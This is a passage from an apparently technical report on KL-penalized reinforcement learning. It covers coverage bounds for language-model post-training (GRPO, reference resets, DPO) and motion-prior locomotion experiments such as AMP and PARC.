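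*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes a test of this effect that varied only the width of the reference's bell curve, keeping its average actions fixed at a level that achieved 60% of the best performance. As the curve narrowed, the KL term and the training gradients exploded, learning became unstable and performance suffered.

The style reward in *AMP* has a limit instead. Let $d_M$ be how often a transition occurs in the recordings and $d_\pi$ how often the policy produces it. A perfect discriminator, one that minimizes its squared error at every transition, outputs $(d_M - d_\pi)/(d_M + d_\pi)$. Substituting this into the style reward gives

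$$r^S = 1 - \left(\frac{d_\pi}{d_M + d_\pi}\right)^2$$

The style reward for a transition is 0.75 if the policy produces it exactly as often as the recordings do, 0.17 if the policy produces it ten times as often, and 0, the minimum, if the recordings lack it. With style weighted at 0.5, a policy that departs from the recordings therefore loses at most 0.5 in reward per step, however strange the movement is.

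This refines the earlier example of the humanoid at the wall, which assumed that strolling earned the full style reward. Against a perfect discriminator, a stroll that matches the recordings earns 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 per step, so perfect climbing earns more, at 0.5. With the weights that Escontrela and colleagues used, strolling still earns more, at 0.49 against 0.35 for climbing. Real discriminators are less precise. Peng and colleagues deliberately smooth theirs with a gradient penalty, which discourages steep changes in the discriminator's output around recorded movements.

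A limit on the loss per step matters most when the unrecorded movement is brief. For example, a humanoid might have an episode of 300 steps, or ten seconds at the 30 decisions per second used in *AMP*, with a wall between it and its goal. Climbing over takes 30 steps and earns no style reward, which loses at most 15 points, ignoring discounting. If the humanoid then collects the full task reward for the remaining 270 steps, it gains 135 points, far more than the climb loses. Similarly, the best policy for the ladder-climbing robot closes its hand properly, because this loses at most 0.5 points per step and lets the robot climb.

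Ending the episode early reverses the result. In most *AMP* tasks, training stops an episode as soon as any part of the body except the feet touches the ground. Peng and colleagues switched this rule off for movements like rolling, because it would have made them impossible to practice. If a similar rule ended the episode when the humanoid put a hand on the wall, the humanoid would lose all later reward, including everything on the far side. That loss is finite, but in practice it would rule out the climb. A larger task weight would not help, because the humanoid would never receive the reward it multiplies.

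A frozen decoder prevents the policy from making any movement the decoder cannot output, but it does not penalize the movements it can output. A movement from one clip in a thousand is penalized no more than walking, provided the decoder learned to reproduce it.

| Anchor | Cost of a behavior the reference lacks | Can a larger task reward overcome it? |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, averaged over the policy's responses | Infinite at zero probability, otherwise grows with the logarithm of rarity | Yes, unless the reference probability is zero |
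| KL penalty, averaged over the reference's responses | No direct charge | Yes |
| *AMP* style reward | At most the style weight per step | Yes |
| Ending the episode on departure | All later reward | Only if the reward arrives before the episode ends |
| Frozen decoder | Not applicable: the policy cannot produce what the decoder cannot output | No |

### The best policy and the trained one

All of these results describe optima, which a trained policy can miss because the network cannot represent the best policy or because training fails to find it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) proves that an equilibrium exists between two models with KL penalties, but notes that this does not guarantee that any set of network weights achieves it or that gradient-based training will reach it.

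Dymetman gives a small example of the first problem. Responses are sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct, and together they make up about 35% of the reference's output. The policy sees only the middle token when it chooses the last, so it cannot reproduce the reference's proportions among the correct sequences. At β = 0.2, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on three sequences, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on one. The exact formula would have kept all nine in proportion. Real language models can look back at the whole text, but Dymetman cites proofs that even they cannot match the filtered model for some simple checks. Experiments are needed to measure how much variety they lose in practice.

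Search can fail even when coverage is good. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a case where a basic training method makes the best response exponentially rare before it can recover.

The formula still helps to diagnose such failures. A common measure of a language model's range is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. Wu and colleagues prove that with a reward of 0 or 1, the best policy multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor, which is at least 1. Its expected pass@k is therefore at least as high as the reference's for every *k*. If a trained model reliably solves fewer problems than its reference when both get many attempts, the KL-penalized objective is not the cause. The loss must come from the network, the training process or a reward that differs from the one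 in the proof.

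## Mathematical results on what training can find

The closed-form solution gives the optimal policy under a KL penalty, but a training algorithm has to find that policy by trying responses and scoring them. In language model training, the policy usually generates those responses itself, so it learns almost nothing from a good answer that it almost never generates, however high the reward.

### The cost of finding a rare answer

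*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* measures how readily a policy produces the best answers by its *response coverage*:

$$C_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\text{best}\,|\,x)}\right]$$

Here π(best | *x*) is the total probability of the highest-reward responses to prompt *x*. For one prompt, response coverage is the expected number of samples needed to get a best response, so a smaller number means better coverage. A policy that gives a best response one time in six has a response coverage of 6, and one that does so one time in a million has a response coverage of 1,000,000. A few hard prompts can dominate the average. If 99 prompts in 100 have a success rate of one half and the last has a success rate of one in a million, the response coverage is about 10,000.

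Best-of-N sampling uses the base model without training it. It draws *N* responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. If each response has probability *p* of being a best one, the chance that all *N* miss is

$$(1-p)^N \le e^{-Np} \le \frac{1}{Np}$$

Averaged over prompts, the failure rate is at most $C_{base}/N$, so $C_{base}/\varepsilon$ samples per prompt are enough for a failure rate of ε. For a single prompt, the exponential form is much tighter. Finding the one-in-a-million answer with 99% probability takes about 4.6 million samples, while the simpler bound gives 100 million.

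Rare answers are harder to find through training. REINFORCE, the basic method that PPO and GRPO build on, estimates its gradient by averaging $r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$ over sampled responses. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, wrong answers contribute zero, so a batch without a right answer produces no update.

GRPO compares responses to the same prompt. It samples a group of them and gives response *i* the advantage

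$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If the whole group fails or the whole group succeeds, every reward equals the mean and every numerator is zero. (A small constant in the denominator avoids division by zero.) With groups of 16 and a success rate of 10%, about 81% of groups contain both outcomes. At a success rate of 1%, about 15% do, and at one in a million, about one group in 62,500 does. A KL penalty still produces a gradient in an all-failed group, but it only pulls the policy back toward the reference.

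Larger batches help only up to a point, because even the exact gradient is tiny. If a policy has one adjustable score for the right answer and one for everything else, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, the gradient of the success rate *p* with respect to the right answer's score is *p*(1 − *p*), or about a millionth in the running example. At a learning rate of 0.2, the policy needs about 2.5 million steps along the exact gradient to reach a 50% success rate. This calculation treats the prompt in isolation. In a real network, all prompts share the same weights, so training on easier problems can raise the success rate on harder ones before the policy has ever solved them.

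A better search algorithm can reduce the number of responses that must be scored, but not always the number that must be generated. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) counts the two separately. Earlier algorithms that seek out informative responses can learn from a modest number of scored responses even when the base model covers the good ones poorly, but nobody has shown how to run them efficiently. The paper proves a lower bound on generation using a problem in which one good response is hidden among many. An algorithm can find that response only by searching blindly through the policy's parameters or by sampling until it appears. Unless the algorithm scores at least an eighth of all possible responses, the number it must generate grows with the smaller of an exponential in 1/β and the largest factor by which the best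 penalized policy raises the probability of any response.

That factor links the amount of search needed to the strength of the penalty. For the one-in-a-million answer, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the factor from about 21,600 to about a million. Weakening the penalty therefore makes the target harder to find, even though it also makes the behavior worth reaching.

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm that nearly matches their bound. It draws many responses from the reference and requests scores mainly for pairs that differ in ways it hasn't yet seen. They show that the algorithm may need much less computation if it can restart generation from any partial response. For example, an answer that requires 20 choices, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about one in a million, even though no single choice is rare. The result about restarting needs an extra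 assumption about which policies the model can represent. All of these results concern *softmax-linear* policies, in which training adjusts only the weights on a fixed set of features.

### What pretraining passes on

The base model's coverage comes from its training text. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study this link with a quantity they call the coverage profile. With $\pi_D$ for the distribution that produced the text and $\hat\pi$ for the trained model, it is

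$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = P_{y\sim\pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y|x)}{\hat\pi(y|x)} \ge N\right]$$

"The Coverage Principle" studies a model's coverage profile, which is the share of responses drawn from the data distribution that the model makes at least *N* times less likely than the data distribution does. It proves that if the data distribution does well on the task, a low value is both necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to succeed with about *N* samples. It also shows that next-token prediction improves the coverage profile faster than it improves cross-entropy, the usual measure of prediction error.

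The difference matters because cross-entropy adds up small errors over a whole response. In a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence between the data distribution and the model grew in proportion to response length, while the coverage profile did not. In one training run, the divergence kept falling while coverage got worse, so the checkpoint with the best prediction score was not the best starting point for sampling.

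Good coverage of the training text does not make up for a gap in that text. Chen and colleagues point out that if the data distribution solves a task 10% of the time, a coverage failure of ε can become a task failure of 10ε. The same reasoning gives a factor of a million for a behavior that appears once in a million examples. A training set of 100,000 examples would probably not include that behavior, and a model trained on it might give the behavior no probability. The model's coverage failure would then be one in a million, but it would fail every time on a task that requires the behavior.

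### How training can lose good coverage

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* proves that a base model with good coverage is not always a safe starting point, even with a penalty to keep the policy near it. The proof uses a deliberately simple case with one prompt. The best response has a reward of 1, a runner-up has 1 − 3ε, and about 1/ε other responses have 0. The base model gives the best response a probability of 1/6 and the runner-up 1/3, and splits the remaining half equally among the others. Its response coverage is 6, so Best-of-N would find the best response with 99% probability in 26 samples.

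REINFORCE then follows the exact gradient, which rules out sampling noise as the cause of any failure. Without a penalty, the gradient for the score of response *i* is

$$\pi(i)\,\big(r(i) - J\big)$$

where *J* is the policy's current average reward. The factor π(*i*) favors responses that are already common. A good runner-up can therefore gain faster than a better but rarer response.

A second example in the paper illustrates this with one response worth 1, a runner-up worth 0.8, and 100 responses worth 0. The best response starts with a probability of 1/16 and the runner-up with 1/3, so the average reward is 0.329. The gradient is 0.0625 × 0.671 = 0.042 for the best response and 0.333 × 0.471 = 0.157 for the runner-up. After one step at a learning rate of 1, the runner-up has risen from 33.3% to 36.9% and the average reward to 0.356, but the best response has fallen from 6.25% to 6.16%.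 As the runner-up becomes dominant, the average reward approaches 0.8, and progress nearly stops because the best response has both a small probability and a small advantage.

The theorem gives lower bounds on how bad this *coverage collapse* becomes before the policy can settle within ε of the best possible reward. The average reward rises throughout the collapse. At a learning rate of 0.2, the bounds are:

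| Target shortfall ε | Runner-up's reward | Response coverage at its worst, at least | Steps with a KL penalty, at least | Steps without a penalty, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 1.7 | 1 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 0.997 | 390 | 680 | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.0001 | 0.9997 | 10¹⁰ | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 10²⁷⁰ |

At ε = 0.01 the bounds are almost uninformative, since the response coverage starts at 6. They become strong only when the designers require a very small shortfall, and a policy that settles on the runner-up loses just 3ε in reward. The theorem is strong evidence that a policy can lose the best response while its reward rises, but it provides little evidence about how much reward a typical training run loses this way.

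The KL penalty fails to prevent the collapse because it averages over the policy's own responses. A policy that abandons the best response and keeps the others in proportion has a divergence of only ln(6/5), or 0.18 nats. The penalty must also be weak. In the closed-form optimum, the runner-up is $2e^{-3\varepsilon/\beta}$ times as likely as the best response, so staying within ε of the best reward requires β to be at most about 2.2ε. For ε = 0.001, the penalty for abandoning the best response is then at most about 0.0004 in units of reward. The penalty favors a response more strongly as its probability falls below the reference probability, but this effect grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the two, and the gradient multiplies it by the response's shrinking probability.

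In the illustrative example, a strong penalty of β = 1.28 keeps the policy close enough to the base model to preserve coverage, but the best policy under that penalty has an average reward of only 0.47. Under a weaker penalty of β = 0.042, the best policy has an average reward of 0.991, but REINFORCE goes through the collapse before first reaching 0.99 at step 7,364.

### Resetting the reference

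*Reference resets* keep the penalty strong but change the reference policy during training. The algorithm trains for a while against the current reference, makes the resulting policy the new reference, and repeats. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* analyzes this as an approximate form of mirror descent, an optimization method that takes a series of steps, each penalized for its distance from the previous point. The paper writes the penalty coefficient as 1/η, which this report calls β.

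If each stage finds its exact optimum, it multiplies the probability of every response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. After *t* stages, the policy is

$$\pi_t(y|x) \propto \pi_{base}(y|x)\,e^{t\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is exactly the best policy for a fixed reference with a coefficient of β/*t*. Resets therefore don't enlarge the set of policies that the method can reach in principle. They are a safer way to reach policies that a weak fixed penalty also allows. Exact resets can't introduce a response that has zero probability under the base model or remove a flaw that doesn't affect the reward.

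The formula also leads to a bound on how fast the reward rises. Since $\pi_t$ is the best policy at coefficient β/*t*, it scores at least as well, penalty included, as the base model restricted to its best responses. That restricted model earns the maximum reward *J\** at a divergence of ln(1/*p*) on a prompt with success rate *p*. Averaging over prompts gives

$$J^* - J(\pi_t) \le \frac{\beta \ln C_{base}}{t}$$

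Because of the logarithm, the number of resets needed is far less sensitive to poor coverage than the number of samples needed. For the one-in-a-million answer at β = 1, the exact formula gives a success rate of 50% after 14 resets and 99% after 19. But training still has to find the optimum at each stage, and in the early stages the gradient nearly vanishes, as before.

Real stages are inexact. The main theorem allows for this if every stage ends within a KL divergence of

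$$\frac{1}{64\,C_{base}\,T^2\ln(eT)}$$

from its exact target, where *T* is the number of stages. The final shortfall is then at most β ln(2*C*_base)/*T*. On most prompts, every policy along the way also gives a best response at least half as often as the base model did. "Most" is a real qualification: with 100 stages, the guarantee covers at least 79% of prompts. The tolerance is also very strict. With 100 stages and a response coverage of 6, it is about 5 × 10⁻⁸ nats.

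For softmax-linear policies, a version of PPO with resets meets this tolerance in a number of gradient steps that grows as $C_{base}/\varepsilon^3$, up to logarithmic factors and the scale of the reward. On the collapse example, REINFORCE with a fixed reference needs a number of steps that grows exponentially in $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. PPO therefore needs fewer steps when $\varepsilon$ is small enough, but if the hidden constants in its bound are ignored, the proven lower bound for REINFORCE with a penalty exceeds $1/\varepsilon^3$ only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0001.

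In the illustrative example, with β = 1.28 and a reset every 100 steps, training reached a reward of 0.99 in 2,911 steps, compared with 7,364 for the fixed reference. That is about 29 resets, close to the 30 that the exact formula predicts. Resetting every 10 steps took 520 steps, so solving each stage accurately was not necessary in this case. Both methods used exact gradients and known rewards on a problem with 102 possible responses. Language model training also takes far fewer steps per stage than the theory requires, commonly one to four, so experiments are needed to tell whether resets help there.

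### Learning from a fixed set of responses

Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train the policy only on a fixed set of response pairs in which someone has marked the preferred one, so the policy never learns from new responses it generates. DPO's formula comes from the same KL-penalized objective as reinforcement learning from human feedback, and its inventors presented the two methods as equivalent. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that this equivalence fails when the data have gaps.

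Their counterexample has three responses, and the reference policy produces only two of them. DPO compares the policy with the reference only on responses in the data, so a policy can fit the data almost perfectly and still put some probability on the third response, which makes its KL divergence from the reference infinite. Reinforcement learning avoids this by measuring the divergence on the policy's own samples. If the reward model's scores lie between −*R* and *R*, the divergence of the best policy is at most 2*R*/β. Reinforcement learning therefore needs the reference to cover only policies within that bound, whereas DPO needs it to cover every response that any policy might give.

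Even this weaker condition can be hard to meet. With a divergence of about 1 nat, a policy that gives some response 10% of the time can make that response up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as common as it was in the reference. An error that is small when averaged over the reference's responses can therefore be large when averaged over the policy's.

Song and colleagues tested a remedy that supplements DPO with a KL penalty computed on fresh samples. On a summarization task with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, it cut the KL divergence from 44.9 to 27.1 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 42.2% to 46.4%. Since the added samples need no labels, the improvement supports the view that part of DPO's weakness lies in which samples its constraint toward the reference policy covers.

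Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, studies a learner that must work entirely from data that the reference policy collected, in a world where the same action can have different outcomes. A robot whose foot sometimes slips is in this position. Text generation isn't, because adding a word to a text always has the same result. For text with a total reward between 0 and 1, the best penalized policy makes no response more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as common as in the reference. With random outcomes, that limit can fail because luck compounds along a path. Liu proves a replacement. If *H* is the effective number of steps in an episode, each with a reward of at most 1, then any event *E* satisfies

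$$P_{ref}(E) \ge e^{-2.75H/\beta}\,P^*(E)^{1+6H/\beta}$$

where $P^*$ is its probability under the best penalized policy. At β = 10*H*, an event that occurs 1% of the time under the best policy occurs at least 0.05% of the time in the reference data. At β = *H* the guarantee has shrunk to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶.

This bound is enough to prove that a cautious algorithm can learn from reference data without a separate assumption about coverage. In the proof, the amount of data needed grows as the allowed error shrinks, with an exponent of 1 + 6*H*/β. Halving the error takes about 39 times as much data at β = 1.4*H*, and about 2 × 10¹⁸ times as much at β = 0.1*H*. At β = 1.4*H*, the policy can barely depart from the reference, since it never changes an action's probability by more than a factor of about 2. If total reward is scaled to run from 0 to 1, this β is 1.4, well above the values commonly used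 in language model training. Liu also reports that, at the sample sizes in the simulations, the bounds were weaker than the known loss from keeping the reference policy. The bounds establish that learning is possible in principle, but not how much data a designer should collect.

The algorithm's penalty for uncertainty matters most when β is small. In one of Liu's examples, the reference chooses a main action half the time, and that action succeeds 75% of the time. It spreads its other choices over so many rare actions that the data contain about one trial of each. Each rare action succeeds 50% of the time, so many have a perfect record after a single trial. A learner that relies on the raw averages puts at least half its probability on such actions and loses a constant fraction of the possible reward. Liu's algorithm avoids this error by subtracting the penalty from each estimate.

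### Protection against a wrong reward

The same problem arises when a reward model makes a mistake about a rare response. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyze Best-of-N with an imperfect reward model. If $\varepsilon_{RM}^2$ is the model's mean squared error on the reference's responses, and *C* measures how well the reference covers a good policy, the loss is at most of the order of

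$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N\,\varepsilon_{RM}^2}$$

with logarithmic factors left out. More samples shrink the first term, because a good response is more likely to be among them. They enlarge the second, because a badly overrated one is too. Suppose the reward model is perfect except on a single worthless response with a probability of one in a million, which it scores above everything else. Its mean squared error is then about a millionth. With 1,000 samples, Best-of-N picks that response 0.1% of the time, and with a million samples 63% of the time. But a million samples is also roughly what it takes to find a good answer that rare. In an experiment on grade-school math problems, accuracy first rose and then fell as *N* increased, while the reward model's scores kept rising.

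Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one on the χ² divergence and prove that the result is as good as any method can guarantee from the same information, up to a constant factor. The KL penalty lets the policy multiply a response's probability by an exponential function of the reward, while the χ² penalty allows only a linear one. At β = 0.05, the best policy under the χ² penalty gives the one-in-a-million answer 0.002% of the time, against 99.8% under the KL penalty. This protects the policy well if the reward model has overrated the answer, but it also keeps the policy from giving the answer when it is right, because the reference probability is the same in both cases.

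Resets weaken this protection, and their guarantees assume that the reward is correct. If the reward is faulty, each stage amplifies the fault under the same iterate formula. In the earlier example, the reward model scored fake citations 0.2 too high, and 70% of the reference's correct answers contained them. With a fixed reference and β = 1, the best policy includes them in 74% of its correct answers. With resets at the same β, that share rises to 94.5% after ten stages and 99.7% after 25. In effect, every reset lowers the coefficient on the divergence from the original model, and the coefficient approaches zero as the number of resets grows.

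The drift is also easy to miss. In this example, no stage moves the policy more than about 0.004 nats from its current reference, but after ten stages the policy is 0.19 nats from the original. Designers who reset the reference can keep measuring the divergence from the original model and can limit the number of stages. They can also retrain the reward model as the policy changes, so that it learns from the responses it now scores. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* notes that the training recipe for DeepSeekMath, a language model for mathematics, resets the reference when it retrains the reward model.

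## Locomotion experiments where the needed movement is missing

In the mathematical results, a gap in the reference is a small probability. For simulated characters and robots, the gap depends on what people have recorded, which is mostly upright movement on flat ground. Locomotion experiments can show what happens when a task needs other kinds of movement, and whether filling the gap always requires new recordings.

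### What motion libraries contain and lack

Sajelian, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *EgoHTR*, compared 14 datasets of human movement, including their own. Three of the best-known supply body movement without a detailed model of the surroundings:

| Library | Year | Hours | Average sequence | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMASS | 2019 | 42 | 13 seconds | Indoor |
| LaFAN1 | 2020 | 4.6 | 3.6 minutes | Indoor |
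| BONES-SEED | 2026 | 288 | 7 seconds | Indoor |
| EgoHTR | 2026 | 1.37 | 1.5 minutes | Indoor, outdoor and rough terrain |

Of the 14 datasets compared, only EgoHTR is labeled as rough terrain, and it is less than 0.5% as long as BONES-SEED. The label is coarse, though, since SLOPER4D also includes people climbing stairs in a city but isn't labeled as rough.

Reference data can also lack the surroundings in which a movement was recorded. If a recording of a climb leaves out the wall, a policy cannot learn from it which movements different walls require. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) say in *T-GMP* that their method needs every pose paired with a map of the ground at that moment, so it cannot directly use large public libraries, which lack these maps.

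Recordings of climbing, crawling and moving over rough ground are scarce largely because they are hard to make. A motion-capture studio has to build the terrain indoors and, for parkour, hire athletes. Obstacles block the view of fixed cameras. Wearable sensors work outdoors, but their estimate of the wearer's position drifts. A person can also steer a robot remotely and record its movements. *Learning Scene-Aware Humanoid Locomotion through 3D Clutter from Immersive Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this captures only skills the robot already has, which excludes crawling.

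### Removing clips from the reference

One of the *AMP* experiments comes close to varying coverage alone. Peng and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to move in a commanded direction and at a commanded speed, changing only the clips the discriminator learned from. The full set held 434 seconds of walking, jogging and running. One limited set held 230 seconds of walking, and another held 204 seconds of running. The limited sets' durations and clip counts add up to those of the full set, so each seems to be the full set with one kind of movement removed.

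| Clips in the reference | Task return (0 = lowest possible, 1 = highest) |
|---|---|
| Walking and running | 0.90 |
| Running only | 0.63 |
| Walking only | 0.46 |

With the full set of clips, the humanoid walked at about 1 meter per second, jogged at about 2.5 and ran as the commanded speed approached 4.5. With only walking clips, it never ran and fell short of the faster commands, and with only running clips, it could not match the slower ones.

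The full-set policy shows that the body and the simulator allow both gaits, so the gait missing from each limited reference set was still physically possible. The style reward may have discouraged it. With equal weights for style and task, a humanoid that breaks into an unrecorded run can lose up to 0.5 per step in style reward, and the better speed match may not make up for that. Or training may never have found a stable run without clips to guide it. Repeating the test with a larger task weight would have helped distinguish these explanations, but Peng and colleagues did not do so.

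Removing clips also halved the amount of data, but this is unlikely to explain the result. On a different task, reaching a target location, a policy trained on one 18-second clip of a zombie-like shuffle scored 0.50, compared with 0.63 for a policy trained on the full 434 seconds. On a ball-dribbling task, the scores were 0.60 and 0.78. A short clip of a usable gait can therefore support tasks it does not show.

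### What AMP policies composed

The AMP policies often rearranged or adapted recorded movements to do things their clips did not show. The walk-and-punch policy described earlier, which scored 0.73, is one example. Another policy learned to cross an obstacle course from 22 seconds of running, leaping and rolling. It leapt over gaps and rolled under overhead barriers, using a height profile of the ground ahead to choose the movement. A third, trained on 14 seconds of cartwheels, cartwheeled across narrow stepping stones.

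After Peng and colleagues added clips of people getting up off the ground to the locomotion set, the humanoid learned to recover from falls. When it fell forward, it tucked into a roll that let it get up sooner, although no clip showed that roll. This is direct evidence that the anchor does not rule out unrecorded movement. It fits the earlier calculation that a brief departure loses little reward if it leads to many more steps of reward, though the discriminator may also have scored the roll as fairly similar to recorded movements.

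On the obstacle course, the policies had a return of only 0.27, with a spread of 0.10 across training runs. On the stepping stones, they had a return of 0.43 with cartwheels and 0.56 with jumps. A return of 1 may be physically unreachable, so these figures are not success rates, but they are low enough to allow for many failures. The policies mostly performed skills one at a time. Peng and colleagues note that tasks that require several skills at once, such as waving while walking, may need a different kind of motion prior.

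Adding clips that cover a movement well does not guarantee that the trained policy will use it. With large and varied datasets, AMP policies tended to imitate a small subset of the movements and leave out others that might have suited the task better.

### A robot dog at unrecorded speeds

Escontrela and colleagues tested a smaller gap on a real robot. Their 4.5 seconds of data showed a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning in place, but not at the speeds they later commanded. The policy still followed the commanded speeds and navigated a route with sharp turns. When the commanded speed jumped from 1 to 2 meters per second, the policy switched from a pace, in which the legs on each side move together, to a canter, which has a moment with all four feet off the ground.

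| Commanded speed (m/s) | Speed with AMP | Speed with a hand-designed style reward | Cost of transport with AMP | Cost of transport with a hand-designed style reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 1.07 | 1.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 1.37 |
| 1.2 | 1.11 | 1.28 | 1.02 | 1.40 |
| 1.6 | 1.52 | 1.67 | 1.12 | 1.41 |

The AMP policy was 4% to 10% too slow at every speed. A policy trained with 13 hand-written style terms and no dog data had errors of similar size, running 3% to 10% too fast. Anchoring the AMP policy to the dog data therefore reduced its accuracy only slightly, if at all, and it used less energy than the other policy.

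The needed speeds were close to those of the dog's recorded gaits, so the result from Escontrela and colleagues shows that a policy can interpolate between recorded movements. Because they did not remove a gait from the data or ask the robot to climb, the result provides little evidence about what a policy does when a whole skill is missing.

### Reference policies that are confident where they have no data

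A gap can do more harm when the reference is a policy and training penalizes KL divergence from it. Researchers often build the reference policy by fitting a neural network to expert demonstrations. In each state, the network outputs a mean action and a variance, which expresses how far the expert's action might be from the mean. In states missing from the demonstrations, the variance should be large, because the data don't show what the expert would do.

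*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* shows that a reference policy's variance can be lower away from the demonstrations than near them. Training fits the network to the demonstrated actions but does not constrain its predictions elsewhere. In a task where a simulated hand opens a door, the reference policy was most confident away from the demonstrations, where its mean action was least reliable. Its variance was small near the demonstrations and even smaller away from them, where it kept shrinking as training continued.

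The paper's main proposition explains why this disrupts training. If the reference has mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$ in a state, then the KL penalty contributes to the policy's gradient through

$$\nabla_a \log \pi_0(a\,|\,s) = -\frac{a-\mu_0(s)}{\sigma_0^2(s)}$$

For an action at a fixed distance from the reference's mean, the pull back toward that mean is inversely proportional to the variance, so it grows without limit as the variance approaches zero. If an action differs from the mean by 0.2, the pull is 20 at a variance of 0.01 and 200 at a variance of 0.001. The task reward does not increase to match, so the policy learns to copy an action that has effectively no basis in the reference data.

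In the ablation described earlier, which held the mean action fixed, the researchers set the variance to 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001. They also tried smaller values, but the gradients grew too large for the computer to represent.

Their fix replaces the neural network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that bases each prediction on its similarity to recorded examples. Its variance is small near the demonstrations and grows with distance from them, so the anchor holds the policy tightly near the demonstrations and loosens farther away. To test whether the variance caused the improvement, the researchers gave every reference the same mean action, which by itself opened the door about 80% of the time. Policies anchored with the Gaussian process's variance then succeeded nearly 100% of the time, while those anchored with variances from several kinds of neural network reached at most 20% and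 later got worse.

The neural networks in these experiments already had a minimum variance of about 0.01, but this did not solve the problem because their variance still did not rise in unfamiliar states. Averaging several networks did not fully prevent the collapse either.

On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the Gaussian process worked as well with one demonstration of 1,000 steps as with 15 demonstrations. This is one of the few tests that reduce the amount of data while keeping the method fixed, but every demonstration showed the task that the policy had to learn. The result shows that a policy can cope with unvisited states around a demonstrated skill, which is much easier than learning an undemonstrated one. The method also becomes slower as data accumulates. With 15,000 data points, a round of training took 47 seconds, compared with 12 for a neural network.

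### Frozen decoders on new tasks

Peng and colleagues compared AMP with a frozen decoder trained on the same clips. Pretraining the decoder took 300 million samples.

The decoder performed about as well as AMP and learned the tasks faster, not counting its pretraining. The policy searches among more useful options because a random code tends to produce coordinated movement, whereas random joint commands mostly make a body twitch and fall. The drawback, as mentioned earlier, was that unfamiliar codes could lead to unnatural movement.

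This compares two anchors at equal coverage, so it cannot show how well a decoder works when its training clips lack a skill. Two results described earlier come closer to showing that. Merel and colleagues found much better codes for difficult clips by searching for them directly, and Belli and colleagues' robot could run only when its policy could choose from enough code stages. A decoder's failure on a new task is therefore weak evidence about its training clips until someone has searched its codes thoroughly and checked that the policy can use all of them.

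### PARC: filling gaps with generated movement

Xu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *PARC*, tested whether a system can extend its own reference. They began with 14 minutes and 7 seconds of parkour, including climbing, vaulting, jumping and stairs. Most skills appeared at only one obstacle height. To add some variety, the team made 50 versions of each clip by changing the terrain and adjusting the movement to fit. They then repeated the following cycle:

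1. Train a motion generator on the current dataset. The generator is a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into data in small steps. It receives a height map of the nearby ground, a direction of travel and the last two frames, and it produces half a second of movement at a time.
2. Generate movements of up to ten seconds on new terrain. The first two iterations produced about 1,000 each on random arrangements of boxes, and the later ones produced 2,000 each on a large hand-designed terrain. For each movement, the system generates a batch of candidates, keeps the best one and smooths out obvious errors.
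3. Train a tracking policy to reproduce the old and new movements in a physics simulator.
4. Record what the simulated body actually does. The system discards attempts that never reach the end of the movement and adds the rest to the dataset.

The third step is needed because the generator does not model forces. Trained on the small initial dataset, it sometimes made the character run into a wall instead of climbing over it. Xu and colleagues suspected that it was continuing the motion from the previous frames without responding to the terrain. They added a training penalty for motions that pass through the ground and blended the generator's normal output with output generated without the previous frames.

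To measure progress, they used 100 test terrains built by a different procedure from the training terrains:

| Iteration | Distance from the goal at the end (m) | Frames with excessive jerk | Tracking success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.91 | 10.7% | 27% |
| 2 | 1.59 | 4.4% | 44% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 3.2% | 60% |
| 4 | 0.60 | 2.7% | 68% |

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. A frame counts as excessive if any joint's jerk exceeds the maximum in the original recordings. The first two measures describe the generator's raw output. Tracking success is the share of attempts in which the simulated body follows a generated movement from beginning to end.

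The increase from 27% to 68% combines improvements in the tracking policy and the generator. Each policy followed movements from its own iteration's generator, and later generators produced more realistic movements that were probably easier to follow. Testing the last policy on the first generator's movements would have separated the two effects. Each iteration also continued training the previous networks, so some of the gain may come from extra training instead of new data.

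An ablation shows what the physics step contributed. Xu and colleagues trained a second-round generator on the first round's movements without correcting them in simulation. It ended 1.57 meters from the goal on average, about the same as the normal second generator, and passed through the terrain slightly less. But 18.7% of its frames had excessive jerk, against 4.4%, and some of its characters changed direction in midair. The uncorrected data brought the character just as close to the goal, so the main benefit of the physics step was in the quality of the movement. (The uncorrected version also skipped the smoothing, which may explain part of the difference.)

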